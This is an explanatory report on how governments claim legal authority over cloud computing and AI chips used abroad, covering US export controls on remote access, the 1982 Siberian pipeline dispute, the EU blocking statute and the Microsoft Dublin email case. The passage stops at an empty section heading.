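# State authority over cloud computing and AI models hosted or used abroad

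## How a state can claim authority over computers in another country

Cloud computing is the business of renting out computing power, storage or software over a network. A customer sends instructions and data to machines in a data centre, which do the work and send back the results. The customer and the machines can be in different countries, the company that runs the machines can belong to a third, and no chip, file or AI model has to cross a border.

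Authority over computers in other countries became a problem for governments once they began to treat the most powerful chips as a matter of national security. From 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) that Chinese firms could still mostly use such chips over the internet in places where the restrictions did not apply. This is usually called remote access, which means using a chip, a program or a model in another place without anyone handing it over. Whether a government may forbid remote access depends on two much older questions: who outside its borders a state's law can apply to, and what the state can do there if they disobey.

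### What there is to control

Suppose a company headquartered in China rents 1,000 H100 chips in Johor, in southern Malaysia, from a Singaporean-owned operator. The H100 is an AI chip from 2022 that Nvidia designed in the United States and TSMC manufactured in Taiwan. Newer chips exist, but in December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI chip clusters still ran mainly on the H100's generation, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by the think tank Institute for Progress.

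A government that disliked this rental could target the chips, the data centre, the operator, the customer, the model that the customer trains or the data used to train it. The data centre needs land, water and a great deal of electricity, which only Malaysia, the host country, controls. The chips inside it came from an American designer and a Taiwanese factory, and the next shipment will too. The operator has owners, bank accounts and suppliers in several countries, and its staff decide which customers get access. The customer has most of its people and assets in China. The trained model is essentially a file of numbers, called weights, which the customer can copy home over the same connection it uses to reach the data centre. The data may concern people in countries with no other part in the deal.

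How much an operator knows about its customer's work depends on the service it sells. Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents machines and installs whatever software it likes. Under platform as a service (PaaS), the provider also runs the operating system and development tools, and the customer builds on top of them. Software as a service (SaaS) is a finished program that the customer uses online, such as an AI chatbot. The Johor rental is IaaS, so the operator can use know-your-customer checks to find out who the customer is, who owns it and how many chips it uses, but it will usually not see what the chips are computing. A firm that offers its own model as SaaS receives every prompt and can block a single user without interfering with anyone's hardware.

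### Grounds of jurisdiction

Jurisdiction, in international law, is a state's power to make law and apply it. In *The concept of jurisdiction in international law*, the legal scholar Cedric Ryngaert treats it as a question of what connection a state must have to a person or situation before its law applies. Traditionally, that connection was territory, which also kept states out of one another's affairs. Ryngaert doubts that states ever applied this rule strictly. They have made exceptions and interpreted territory itself fairly broadly.

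Territory is still the strongest ground for a state's authority. Malaysia may regulate what happens in Johor, regardless of who owns the building, and the United States may regulate what Nvidia does in California. Nationality lets a state bind its own citizens and companies wherever they are, so China may make rules for a Chinese company's conduct in Malaysia. The effects ground lets a state regulate foreigners abroad whose conduct has substantial consequences inside its borders. Competition authorities use it against foreign cartels that raise domestic prices. The protective ground covers acts abroad that threaten the state's security, and the standard example is counterfeiting its currency.

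The United States would have to base a rule against the Johor rental on the effects or protective principle, since neither the operator nor the customer is American and the computing happens in Malaysia. If the customer is training a model to help design weapons, the protective principle is a reasonable basis, though the harm would depend on later events. If the customer is training a model to recommend shoes, the United States seems to suffer no harm beyond competition.

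The burden of proof therefore matters. In the 1927 *Lotus* judgment, about Turkey's prosecution of a French ship's officer after a collision on the high seas, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may extend its law to conduct abroad unless a rule of international law forbids it. On that view, critics of an American rule must show that international law prohibits it. Most national courts instead tend to follow a 1935 draft convention by Harvard scholars, which requires the state asserting jurisdiction to show a recognised ground for it. No general treaty settles the matter, and the law comes from what states do and what other states tolerate.

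A state's power to enforce a rule abroad is separate from its power to make the rule, and much more limited. Even with good grounds for the rule, a state may not send police, inspectors or bailiffs into another state's territory without consent. American agents, for example, cannot enter the Johor data centre and disconnect the chips without Malaysia's consent. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that controls exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, has statutory authority to investigate and to check shipments abroad. But under *Part 734*, which defines the scope of BIS's rules, its officials are to act with due care in a foreign jurisdiction and, to the extent possible, consistently with the host government's laws.

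A state that wants to compel foreigners abroad mostly acts within its own territory, where it can seize their bank deposits, restrict their access to its market, or order their suppliers to stop serving them. Networks have made this easier, because a provider in California can cut off a user in Malaysia remotely.

### Authority over the item itself

The United States also claims authority over items themselves, which fits none of these grounds neatly. BIS issues the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). An "item subject to the EAR" is a good, program or technology over which BIS asserts authority, and the definition includes all US-origin items "wherever located". If a Malaysian firm buys an American machine and resells it to a Thai firm, the machine is still subject to the EAR, even though no American takes part in the resale.

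Foreign-made goods that contain controlled US content can also fall under the EAR. For most destinations, that content must exceed 25 per cent of the product's value, and for a few embargoed countries, 10 per cent. For some sensitive goods, any amount is enough.

The foreign direct product rule goes further and covers foreign goods that may contain no American parts. Under the version for advanced computing, BIS considers what the product is, how it was made and where it is going. The H100 is on the list of advanced chips. A listed chip from a foreign factory meets the production test if the chip, the factory or any equipment essential to production there, including testing machines, is the direct product of specified US technology or software. TSMC's factories use American equipment, so their advanced chips meet this test. Other versions of the rule apply only to destinations such as Iran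 or supercomputers in China, but the version for advanced chips applies to "any location worldwide". The chips in Johor are therefore subject to the EAR even if they have never been in the United States.

BIS has tried to extend the idea to AI models. In January 2025 it wrote a version that covered the weights of certain models trained abroad on controlled chips. Within months BIS announced that it would not enforce the package that included this version, and in November 2026 it removed the classification for model weights, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

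The objection to these claims is that goods have no nationality, so once a buyer in Malaysia lawfully owns a chip, Malaysian law governs what happens to it. European governments made a similar argument in 1982, when the United States tried to stop European firms from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. The American side replies that buyers take the goods on known terms, which is a strong argument against a buyer who signed a licence condition but a weak one against a third party who agreed to nothing. It also argues that the protective ground for jurisdiction covers goods with military uses, which is plausible for particular dangerous items but much less so for every American product.

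### Which acts need a licence

An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. Whether BIS requires one depends on the item, the destination, the user and the purpose, and on whether someone performs an act that the regulations define. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, a reexport is one between two foreign countries, and an in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user within a foreign country. Sending the H100s from Taiwan to Johor was a reexport. If the operator sold them to a local buyer, that would be an in-country transfer. Renting them out by the hour does not fit these definitions easily, because the chips stay where they are and the operator keeps possession of them.

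Under US export regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export". BIS treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. An engineer in Texas who shows a controlled design to a Chinese colleague may need the same licence as one who emails it to Shanghai. Sharing a password can also require permission if the person sharing it knows that this will release controlled technology or software.

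A "release", however, occurs only when a foreign person inspects or receives something that reveals technology or source code, the human-readable form of a program. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on a model from the AI company Anthropic, argues that it is "a considerable stretch" to call a chatbot exchange a release, because a user who types a question and gets an answer never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. Models that anyone can download raise a different difficulty, because technology and software that their owner has published without restriction, for instance on an open website, mostly fall outside the EAR.

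Many licence requirements depend on what an item is and where it is going, but an end-use control depends on what someone will do with it. BIS has long had an end-use control for supercomputers in China. It applies to a wide range of otherwise ordinary parts if the supplier knows that they will go into such a machine. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access is also an end-use control. It controls the supply of chips for a data centre that will rent them to certain customers.

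BIS can also single out one company by sending it an is-informed letter, a notice that the company now needs a licence for some transaction. BIS can send the letter confidentially, with no public rulemaking. It may also use an individual notice to declare that foreign-made goods are subject to the EAR. BIS can give this notice orally if a written notice follows within two working days.

Most U.S. sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the Treasury restrict transactions and dealings in property without having to show that anything was exported. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover certain cloud-based services. If the Treasury fully sanctioned the Chinese customer, Americans could not do any business with it, including rentals.

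### Measuring a chip

BIS bases its controls on chips on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Chips can process shorter, less precise numbers faster, and multiplying by the length stops a designer from escaping the rule by quoting speeds for those numbers.

For the H100 the sum is easy to check. Lockwood, in *peak FLOPS*, counts 528 specialised cores, each of which performs 1,024 operations per tick of the chip's clock at 16-bit precision. That makes 540,672 operations per tick. At 1.83 billion ticks a second the chip performs about 989.4 trillion operations per second, and so

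TPP = 989.4 × 16 ≈ 15,830.

Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* gives 15,832 for the H200, a later chip with the same processor and more memory. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* gives about half that, 7,912, for the H100. That figure is wrong because it was halved to remove "sparsity", a shortcut for skipping zeros that doubles the advertised speed and that BIS doesn't count, but the 989 trillion already excludes it. Even at 7,912, the H100 is well above 4,800, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as the original threshold.

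Aggregate TPP is the sum of every chip's TPP. The thousand H100s in Johor total about 15.8 million, above the 12 million at which the November 2026 rule begins to apply. About 760 H100s would reach that threshold.

### Five governments and one rental

The ordinary grounds for jurisdiction, together with the American claim of authority over items, would allow the following powers, though a government may not have passed a law to use them.

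| Government | Claim | What it could enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Territory: the building, the chips, the operator's conduct there | Permits, inspections, fines, seizure of the chips |
| Singapore | Nationality: Singaporean companies and owners behind the operator | Orders and fines, backed by assets in Singapore |
| China | Nationality: the customer | Orders to the customer, penalties at home, exclusion of foreign firms from the Chinese market |
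| Taiwan | Territory: TSMC's factories and what leaves them | Export licences for later chips |
| United States | Territory and nationality: Nvidia. Item: the chips. Effects or protection: the rental | Licences, fines on firms with assets in the US, loss of future supply, exclusion from the US market |

Only Malaysia can seize the chips where they are now. The United States could seize them only if they came within its reach, and it would have trouble collecting a fine from an operator with no American assets, because courts do not normally enforce another country's penalties. It can, however, tell Nvidia to stop selling to the operator. BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a named person, American or foreign, from dealings in items subject to the EAR. Losing access to new chips could put a company that rents out AI chips out of business, because it must replace them every few years.

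The threat's force depends on how much the operator needs American chips. A shell company that plans to make its money from one batch and then dissolve has little to fear, but a long-lived operator has a lot to fear while there is no substitute. According to the Institute for Progress, Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, did not plan to have a chip matching the H200 until the last quarter of 2027 at the earliest.

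BIS has most control before the chips ship, because it can attach conditions to a licence. In January 2026 it opened a route for some sales of H200-class chips to China. The rule, published in the Federal Register, requires the recipient to screen its customers and block remote access by unauthorised parties. A recipient who accepts these terms has consented to them, which removes much of the dispute over jurisdiction. BIS has been able to take the same approach to Johor since November 2026. Morrison Foerster reports that advanced chips bound for Malaysia or Singapore now need a licence, with an exclusion for qualifying companies headquartered in the United States.

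The customer's nationality gives China, but not the United States, jurisdiction over the company. American rules instead use nationality to help determine whether a supplier needs a licence. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that, since November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5 (the countries under a US arms embargo, including China), wherever the company itself is located. The sale would have needed a licence if the Chinese company had bought the thousand H100s for its own building in Johor, but the operator bought them and rented them to the company.

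The operator may face orders that it cannot reconcile. The United States could require it to drop the customer, while Malaysia, or China through the operator's business there, could penalise it for doing so. BIS does not resolve this conflict, and a company must still obey both the EAR and foreign law.

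## Disputes over technology and data held abroad, 1982 to 2018

Two disputes produced most of the arguments that governments and cloud companies still use about state authority over technology and data held abroad. In 1982 the United States tried to control what European companies did with American technology they already had. From 2013 to 2018 it tried to obtain a customer's email from a Microsoft data centre in Dublin.

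### The Siberian pipeline

In December 1981 the Polish army imposed martial law and arrested the leaders of Solidarity, a democratic movement. President Reagan held the Soviet Union responsible and looked for a way to punish it. Western European firms were about to help build a pipeline for Siberian gas, backed by 10 to 15 billion dollars in credits from their governments. The United States first blocked exports of pipeline equipment from its own territory. European governments did not join in, but they did not call this first step unlawful, according to a 1993 report for the Institut de Droit International, an association of international lawyers.

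The US Commerce Department's order of 22 June 1982 went much further. European subsidiaries of American companies now needed US permission to export oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, even if it contained no American parts or technology. So did independent European companies that made equipment with American technical data, if they paid royalties to an American firm or had agreed by contract to follow US export rules. This applied even if they had acquired the technology before the order, when it was unrestricted. A company that disobeyed risked losing its "export privileges" under a denial order.

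According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the contract clauses had required foreign buyers and licensees of American technology to promise to obey US rules on resale since the early 1950s. But the United States had not previously used these promises, or the licences, as grounds for controlling goods that foreign firms made themselves.

The European Community, the forerunner of the EU, answered in August with a legal brief, *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982). The brief objected that the order regulated what companies did inside the Community's territory. It also argued that American shareholders did not make a French company American, relying on the *Barcelona Traction* judgment of 1970, in which the International Court of Justice identified a company's nationality by its place of incorporation and registered office. The precedent was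 imperfect because that case concerned which state may bring a claim on a company's behalf, not which state may regulate it.

The brief also argued that goods and technology have no nationality, citing court decisions from Hong Kong and Antwerp. It said a company's signature on a private contract did not strengthen the United States' position, because a company cannot waive its home state's right to object. The brief also pointed out that the United States had passed its own laws to stop American firms from joining foreign boycotts.

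The legal scholar Voetelink (2022) gives more weight to the buyer's consent and thinks it helps explain why allies rarely protest against ordinary US export controls. Voetelink concedes, however, that buyers who depend on American suppliers may have no real choice but to consent.

In the Community's view, the protective ground failed because the United States had not invoked it. The order rested on the foreign policy provisions of the US export statute, which were separate from its national security provisions. The Community also argued that the effects ground failed because selling pipeline equipment to the Soviet Union had no direct and substantial effect inside the United States. These two objections are harder to use against today's controls on AI chips, which BIS justifies on national security grounds, but the objection about territory still applies in full.

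The last part of the brief argued from American law. US courts had begun to weigh foreign interests against American ones before applying a statute abroad, and the Community argued that the government should have done the same before writing the order. The government had also disrupted existing contracts without offering compensation. The Community warned that customers would come to doubt American firms as suppliers, and said the US Chamber of Commerce had given the President the same warning. Cloud providers now make much the same argument about competitiveness.

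A Dutch court soon had to choose between the two positions. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary of an American company, had agreed to sell a French buyer 2,400 strings of geophones (ground vibration sensors) for delivery to the Soviet Union, according to Quimbee's case summary, *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V*. Sensor said that the US order prevented it from delivering. On 17 September 1982 the District Court in The Hague ordered it to deliver anyway. The court held that Sensor was Dutch regardless of who owned its shares, and that the exports would have no direct or illegal consequences for the United States.

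Other governments acted without waiting for their courts. Britain used a 1980 law against foreign interference in trade to order four companies to deliver turbines. France requisitioned the services of Dresser France, a wholly American-owned company, and threatened criminal penalties if it did not complete its compressors. The US Commerce Department responded by denying export privileges to Dresser France and several other European firms, most of which had no American parent. Dresser appealed the order against it within the department, but the official who decided the appeal said that international law was outside his jurisdiction. Dresser then asked a federal judge to suspend the order. The judge refused, despite some doubts about whether the order was lawful.

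Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November 1982, and the department revoked the penalties. He presented this as the result of an agreement with the allies on trade and credit policy towards the Soviet Union. When reporters asked whether he had "caved in" to the Europeans, he said no, according to a transcript from the Reagan Library (1982). The Institut de Droit International report says he lifted the sanctions mostly because the dispute was taking over every meeting with the allies, and because American businesses and both houses of Congress had turned against the order. No American court decided whether the order complied with international law.

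The affair is therefore better evidence of what allies will tolerate than of what the law permits. The same report calls the order untenable because it imposed an American foreign policy decision on states that had judged the same events differently. It adds that a rule that does not contradict the host country's policy might not meet such resistance.

### The European blocking statute

In 1996 the United States passed two more laws aimed at foreign companies. The Helms-Burton Act let Americans sue companies that used property Cuba had confiscated from them, and the other threatened sanctions on foreigners who invested heavily in Iranian or Libyan oil. The EU responded with Regulation 2271/96, usually called the blocking statute, which applies only to the foreign laws listed in its annex. The list originally covered laws on Cuba, Iran and Libya, and the EU updated it in 2018 after the United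 States reimposed sanctions on Iran. The list did not include US export controls on chips.

Article 5 of the statute forbids European companies from complying with the listed laws, whether by acting or by deliberately failing to act. A company can ask the European Commission for an exemption if disobeying the foreign law would seriously damage its interests or the EU's. Article 4 prevents European courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on the listed laws, and Article 6 lets a company that loses money because of those laws sue whoever caused the loss. China has since adopted similar laws.

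In *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice considered a company's decision to end the telephone and internet contracts of an Iranian bank's German branch. The company, Telekom Deutschland, had a parent that earned about half its revenue in the United States. The Court held that the EU's ban on complying with listed US laws applied even though no American authority had ordered the cut-off. A company could normally end a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggested that it was obeying a listed law, it had to prove otherwise. Before cancelling the termination, a national court had to consider whether doing so would place a disproportionate burden on the company.

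Firms often obey US law anyway, because US penalties are much larger. Germany's maximum fine in that case was 500,000 euros. Voetelink reports that the Dutch bank ING settled with the US authorities for 619 million dollars in 2012, and the French bank BNP Paribas for 8.97 billion dollars in 2014. ING's violations included breaches of US sanctions on Cuba that the blocking statute required European companies to ignore. However, the payments had passed through US banks, which gave the United States a territorial claim to jurisdiction.

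Companies facing enforcement in Europe can also worry about US authorities. Duane Morris' *Netherlands* (2025) describes a Dutch freight forwarder that had handled eight shipments of aircraft engines to Iran. When Dutch customs stopped a ninth in October 2024 on suspicion that it broke EU sanctions, the company reported all nine to BIS and the US Treasury's sanctions office the same day.

### Email in Dublin

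In December 2013 a federal magistrate in New York issued a warrant for the contents of an email account that investigators linked to drug trafficking. The investigators served it on Microsoft at its headquarters in Washington State. Microsoft handed over the account information it stored in the United States. It refused to produce the emails, which were stored in Dublin, although it could have retrieved them from its American offices. The court held Microsoft in contempt under an agreement between the two sides that allowed the company to appeal.

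The warrant rested on the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which Congress wrote before such services existed. The government argued that the warrant worked like a subpoena, which requires a company to produce records under its control wherever it keeps them. Microsoft replied that Congress had used the word "warrant", and that American warrants traditionally apply only within the United States.

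In *Microsoft v. United States* (2016), the Second Circuit, the federal appeal court in New York, ruled for Microsoft. US courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, and the judges found no such indication. The government argued that it was applying the statute within the United States. The court disagreed, finding that the statute was mainly about users' privacy and that the invasion of privacy would happen in Dublin, where Microsoft would seize the emails on the government's behalf.

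The link between privacy and the location of a server is the weak point in this reasoning. Microsoft had stored the emails in Dublin because of the country the user entered when signing up, which it did not check. The court did not know the user's nationality or whereabouts. An American in New York could have put emails beyond the reach of a US warrant by claiming to live in Ireland.

The government asked the full Second Circuit to rehear the case, but the judges split evenly in *Microsoft Corp. v. United States* (2017), which left the judgment in place. One of the four dissenters, Dennis Jacobs, compared placing the emails in Ireland to placing Santa Claus at the North Pole. Google's network made the difficulty worse because it automatically moved pieces of an account between countries. In 2017 a magistrate in Philadelphia ordered Google to produce data stored this way, reasoning that any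 invasion of privacy would happen when investigators read it in the United States.

The Supreme Court heard the Microsoft case in February 2018. The government argued that the statute was about disclosure, which would happen in the United States. Microsoft said that copying a letter in Dublin and importing it was a search in Ireland, and that other governments would claim the same power over Americans' emails. Technology companies supporting Microsoft argued that they would have to break foreign laws and lose foreign customers to local competitors.

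Ireland filed a brief that supported neither side. It said it had not given up its sovereignty by staying out of the litigation, and offered to deal quickly with a request under its mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States, which lets each country's authorities ask the other's to collect evidence. Ireland also acknowledged that its own courts could sometimes order a company to produce documents held abroad, so its complaint was more about procedure than about any absolute rule.

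The claim about lost customers is difficult to test, because American firms might have grown faster without the dispute. But later sales give it little support, since customers did not leave those firms in large numbers. Synergy Research Group, a market analyst, estimated that European providers' share of their home cloud market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022.

### The CLOUD Act

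Before the Supreme Court could decide the case, Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act, which became law on 23 March 2018. The act requires providers to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. The government obtained a new warrant under the act, and in April the Court dismissed the case as moot and vacated the earlier judgment for Microsoft.

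The test applies to any provider under US jurisdiction, which can include a foreign company that does enough business in the United States. A parent company may also have control over data that its foreign subsidiary stores. Moving a server from Virginia to Frankfurt therefore does not change the result of the test if staff in Virginia can still retrieve the files.

Microsoft, Apple, Google and Facebook had supported the bill, even though it adopted the government's position that orders could reach data stored abroad. It gave them a procedure for challenging orders and let governments remove legal conflicts by agreement. This suggests that they objected more to being caught between two laws than to American authority over data abroad.

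The challenge procedure is narrow. A provider has 14 days to ask a court to cancel or change an order, and must reasonably believe that the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". A government qualifies only if it has an agreement with the United States under the act and gives providers a similar right to object. The court must find that disclosure would break that law and that justice requires it to intervene. It considers, among other things, both countries' interests, the penalties the provider faces, the customer's ties to the United States, the importance of the evidence and whether investigators could get it another way.

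The agreements also let foreign police send orders directly to American providers, even though US law would otherwise often forbid the providers to comply. The orders must concern serious crime and may not target Americans or people in the United States. Britain's agreement took effect in October 2022 and Australia's in January 2024. They were still the only two agreements in force in 2025, while talks with Canada and the EU continued. In late 2024 the Justice Department told Congress that, under their agreement, Britain had made over 20,000 requests to American providers in two years, almost all for wiretaps, while the United States had made 63 to British providers.

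### A provider caught between two laws

By contrast, Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a foreign court's order to transfer or disclose personal data to be enforced in the EU only if the order is based on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. The article does not ban every disclosure to a foreign authority, because the regulation's other grounds for transferring data still apply.

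Suppose an American provider stores a German customer's email in Frankfurt, and a US court issues a warrant for it in a fraud case. The customer is not American and lives in Germany, so the provider meets the first condition for a challenge. But without an agreement in force with Germany or the EU, it cannot meet the second. It can still ask the court to defer to German and EU interests under ordinary American case law. This request is unlikely to succeed, because the Supreme Court held in *Aérospatiale* (1987) that a foreign law against disclosure does not remove an American court's power to order it. If the provider loses and still refuses, the court can fine it daily until it complies.

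Complying is risky too. This warrant did not go through the legal assistance agreement between the EU and the United States. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, says in its guidelines on Article 48 that the provider needs both a legal basis for handling the data and a ground for sending it abroad. An American legal obligation is not a legal basis under the GDPR, because the obligation must come from EU law or the law of a member state. An emergency that threatened someone's life might justify disclosure, but an ordinary fraud investigation probably would not. The maximum fine for an unlawful transfer is 20 million euros or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

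The provider's best option is to persuade the prosecutors to use the treaty, though that is slower. If the customer is a business, the prosecutors may be able to ask it for the data directly. The provider can also let customers encrypt their files with keys it does not hold, since the CLOUD Act does not require it to be able to decrypt them. This works for storage but much less well for a service that has to read the data.

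A provider can also give up control over access to its customers' data. From 2016 Microsoft offered a German cloud in which a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary controlled that access, but Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for it in 2018.

Europe's objection to the American rule has weakened since 2018. In 2023 the EU adopted its own regulation on electronic evidence, which applies from August 2026. It lets a prosecutor or judge in one member state order a provider that offers services in the EU to produce data, wherever the data is stored. The EU can still object that a particular American order lacks safeguards, but it can hardly argue that the server's location should determine whether a government may demand the data.

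### Copying data and refusing service

A CLOUD Act warrant gives investigators a copy of the data, and the customer can go on using the service. To get the warrant, investigators must persuade a judge that a particular account probably contains evidence of a crime. The act does not let the government order a provider to close an account, refuse a new customer or stop renting computers to companies from a particular country. European fears of disconnection are about orders of that kind.

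To forbid a service, the United States needs a different statute, such as the Export Control Reform Act or the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The government has jurisdiction over an American provider wherever its servers are, because the company is American. It is harder to establish that Congress has given the government power over the service itself, because renting out a chip may not count as exporting it.

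The pipeline order is the closer precedent for a foreign operator with American chips. It prohibited business with a particular destination, and it applied to independent foreign companies because of the technology they used.

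## Renting computing power was not an export: US law from 2009 to 2024

BIS decided in January 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export, and it kept that view through 2024. By then, the machines for rent included chips that required a licence to export to China.

### Three letters about the cloud

Anyone unsure how the EAR apply to a planned transaction can ask BIS for an advisory opinion, a letter that applies the rules to the facts in the request. In October 2008, BIS received a request about companies that sold computing capacity over the internet. Customers stored data or ran programs on the companies' machines. According to the request, the companies could not see what a customer was running.

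The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied that the service was not subject to the EAR because the provider was not sending the customer any goods, software or technology. If a provider sent controlled software, or unpublished manuals or advice on how to use the machines, the EAR would cover those.

When a customer abroad downloads its results from an American server, the data leave the United States, so BIS had to decide who, if anyone, was exporting them. The EAR define an exporter as someone in the United States who has the authority of the main beneficiary of a transaction to decide on sending the item abroad. BIS reasoned that the main beneficiary is the customer, so the provider is normally not the exporter. But a customer abroad cannot be the exporter either, because it is not in the United States, and BIS did not say who the exporter was.

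Nixon Peabody's *The Export Control Implications of Cloud Computing* (2011), a law firm's commentary, concluded that BIS had made the user responsible for compliance. That makes sense for an American engineering firm that keeps controlled designs on a rented server, because the firm knows what the designs are and US courts can fine it. It makes much less sense for a foreign customer whose only connection with the United States is the server.

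The 2009 opinion made an exception for weapons. American providers needed a licence for any service they knew would directly assist missile projects in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere, even if the service was outside the EAR. Knowledge included awareness of a high probability of such use, but BIS did not require providers to ask about a customer's nationality. A provider that cannot see what its customers are running will rarely know that one of them is designing a missile.

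BIS also addressed computers that had already left the United States. One licence exception let companies export certain computers without applying for a licence, provided that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or over a network. The EAR therefore already restricted remote access in 2009, as a condition on exported hardware. BIS said the condition could still bind a cloud company that had received such a computer. It waived the condition only where a cloud spread work across many machines and nobody could tell which customer was using which machine. This practical reason for the waiver would be weak where a customer reserves 1,000 identifiable chips for several months.

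The second opinion, of January 2011, concerned a provider's foreign employees in the United States. A network administrator might see controlled designs that customers had stored, and showing such designs to a foreign person is normally a deemed export. BIS concluded that the provider did not need deemed-export licences for these employees, because it was not the exporter of the customers' data.

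The lawyer Clif Burns attacked this reasoning in Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011). Burns pointed out that a person who shows controlled technology to a foreigner is a deemed exporter without having exported anything, which is why the rules call the export "deemed". BIS's conclusion is easier to defend if the customer released the design by putting it on the server. But then the customer may need the licence, and Burns complained that BIS had not addressed the customer's liability.

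The third opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (November 2014), concluded that no one exports the software when it is provided as SaaS. The foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back, while the program stays where it is. BIS added that technology might still be exported, presumably if, for example, the program's output contained a controlled design.

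The request concerned encryption software that American companies needed a licence to send to some foreign governments. BIS said those governments could use the software on an American server without a licence. It also said that a company could export the software to a private operator in most countries, and that the operator could then let the same governments use it online. Chinese companies later used advanced chips in much the same way, through intermediaries, when they could not obtain the chips directly.

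None of the three opinions was a general rule. BIS warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations, and Latham & Watkins note that all three opinions dealt with the duties of providers, not customers. But Latham & Watkins also credit the 2014 opinion with letting online software grow quickly, because companies did not have to treat every customer interaction as a possible export. This is probably the best commercial argument for the old approach, since a service with millions of users could not apply for a licence each time one of them logged in.

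### Encrypted files on foreign servers

Export rules still caused a problem for customers. An American company that backed up a controlled design to a server in Ireland was sending the design abroad, even if nobody there ever looked at it. The Bureau of Industry and Security addressed this in June 2016 by changing the definition of an export in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*.

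Under the new definition, sending or storing unclassified technology or software is not an export if the owner protects it with approved or equally effective end-to-end encryption and does not deliberately store it in a Country Group D:5 country. The law firm Pillsbury explains that the owner must encrypt the data before it crosses a border and keep it unreadable to third parties on the way. An export happens only when the owner gives someone abroad, or a foreign person in the United States, the means to read the data, such as a password or decryption key.

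For most countries, the 2016 BIS rule therefore made export controls depend on who could read the data rather than where the server was. Congress stopped treating server location as decisive for evidence two years later, in the CLOUD Act. But the BIS rule was about information, and it did not settle whether someone who uses a powerful machine from abroad has received anything that BIS can control.

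### The chip controls of October 2022

Whether renting computing power counted as an export mattered little while foreign customers could buy similar machines themselves. On 7 October 2022 BIS announced that exporting advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, to China would require a licence. It said that AI models trained on such chips could help China design weapons of mass destruction, plan military operations and carry out surveillance. The restrictions also covered Hong Kong, and BIS extended them to Macau in January 2023.

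BIS was concerned about what Chinese organisations would do with the chips, but the main control applied to delivering them. A Chinese laboratory that trained a model on rented chips in another country could produce the same model as one that owned the chips. Under the 2009 opinion, the rental was a service, and the laboratory could download the finished model.

The end-use control for supercomputers in China also dates from the 2022 rule. BIS defined a supercomputer partly by its speed and partly by its size, with a limit of 41,600 cubic feet. It later explained that computers connected over long distances through the internet do not count as one supercomputer, so a cluster in Malaysia did not become a supercomputer in China just because someone in Shanghai was using it.

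Chinese companies could also still buy the chips if they installed them in a country the controls did not cover. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) cited credible public reports that Chinese firms were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries, and using and running data centres outside China that contained them. The bureau responded with a much broader rule in October 2023, most of which took effect on 17 November.

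### The 2023 rule and the headquarters test

BIS had found that some chips below the 2022 limits were almost as useful for training AI models as the restricted ones. The new rule kept the threshold of 4,800 TPP but added a second test, performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area. A data-centre chip with a TPP of only 1,600 now came under the strictest control if its density was at least 5.92. This was meant to stop companies from buying many small chips that together matched a few restricted ones.

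The rule also required licences for many more destinations, because BIS feared that companies there would pass chips on to China. These were countries that the United States had concerns about over national security or missile technology, or had placed under an arms embargo, except for some close partners. BIS said it would normally approve applications for most of these countries, but would normally refuse them for China, Macau and the other D:5 countries.

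In the rest of the world, including Malaysia, the rule introduced the headquarters test for buyers with a head office or parent in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS said that without this test such companies could set up data centres abroad and keep training their AI models there. It gave a Chinese cloud provider operating outside China as an example of a target.

Under the test, the United States in 2023 treated a company incorporated in Malaysia as Chinese because its parent was Chinese. European governments had objected to similar reasoning in the 1982 pipeline dispute, when the United States treated Dresser France as American because of its parent. The American position is stronger this time, since the test determines when a supplier must apply for a licence and does not by itself make the subsidiary answerable to US law. But it still lets the United States restrict a company that Malaysia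 regards as its own and has not itself restricted.

The test also depends on what the supplier knows. A company can hide its ultimate parent behind several layers of ownership, and a supplier in another country may have no access to the records. BIS asked the public how it should define a company's headquarters and whether suppliers could get the information they needed.

### Why the rental stayed outside

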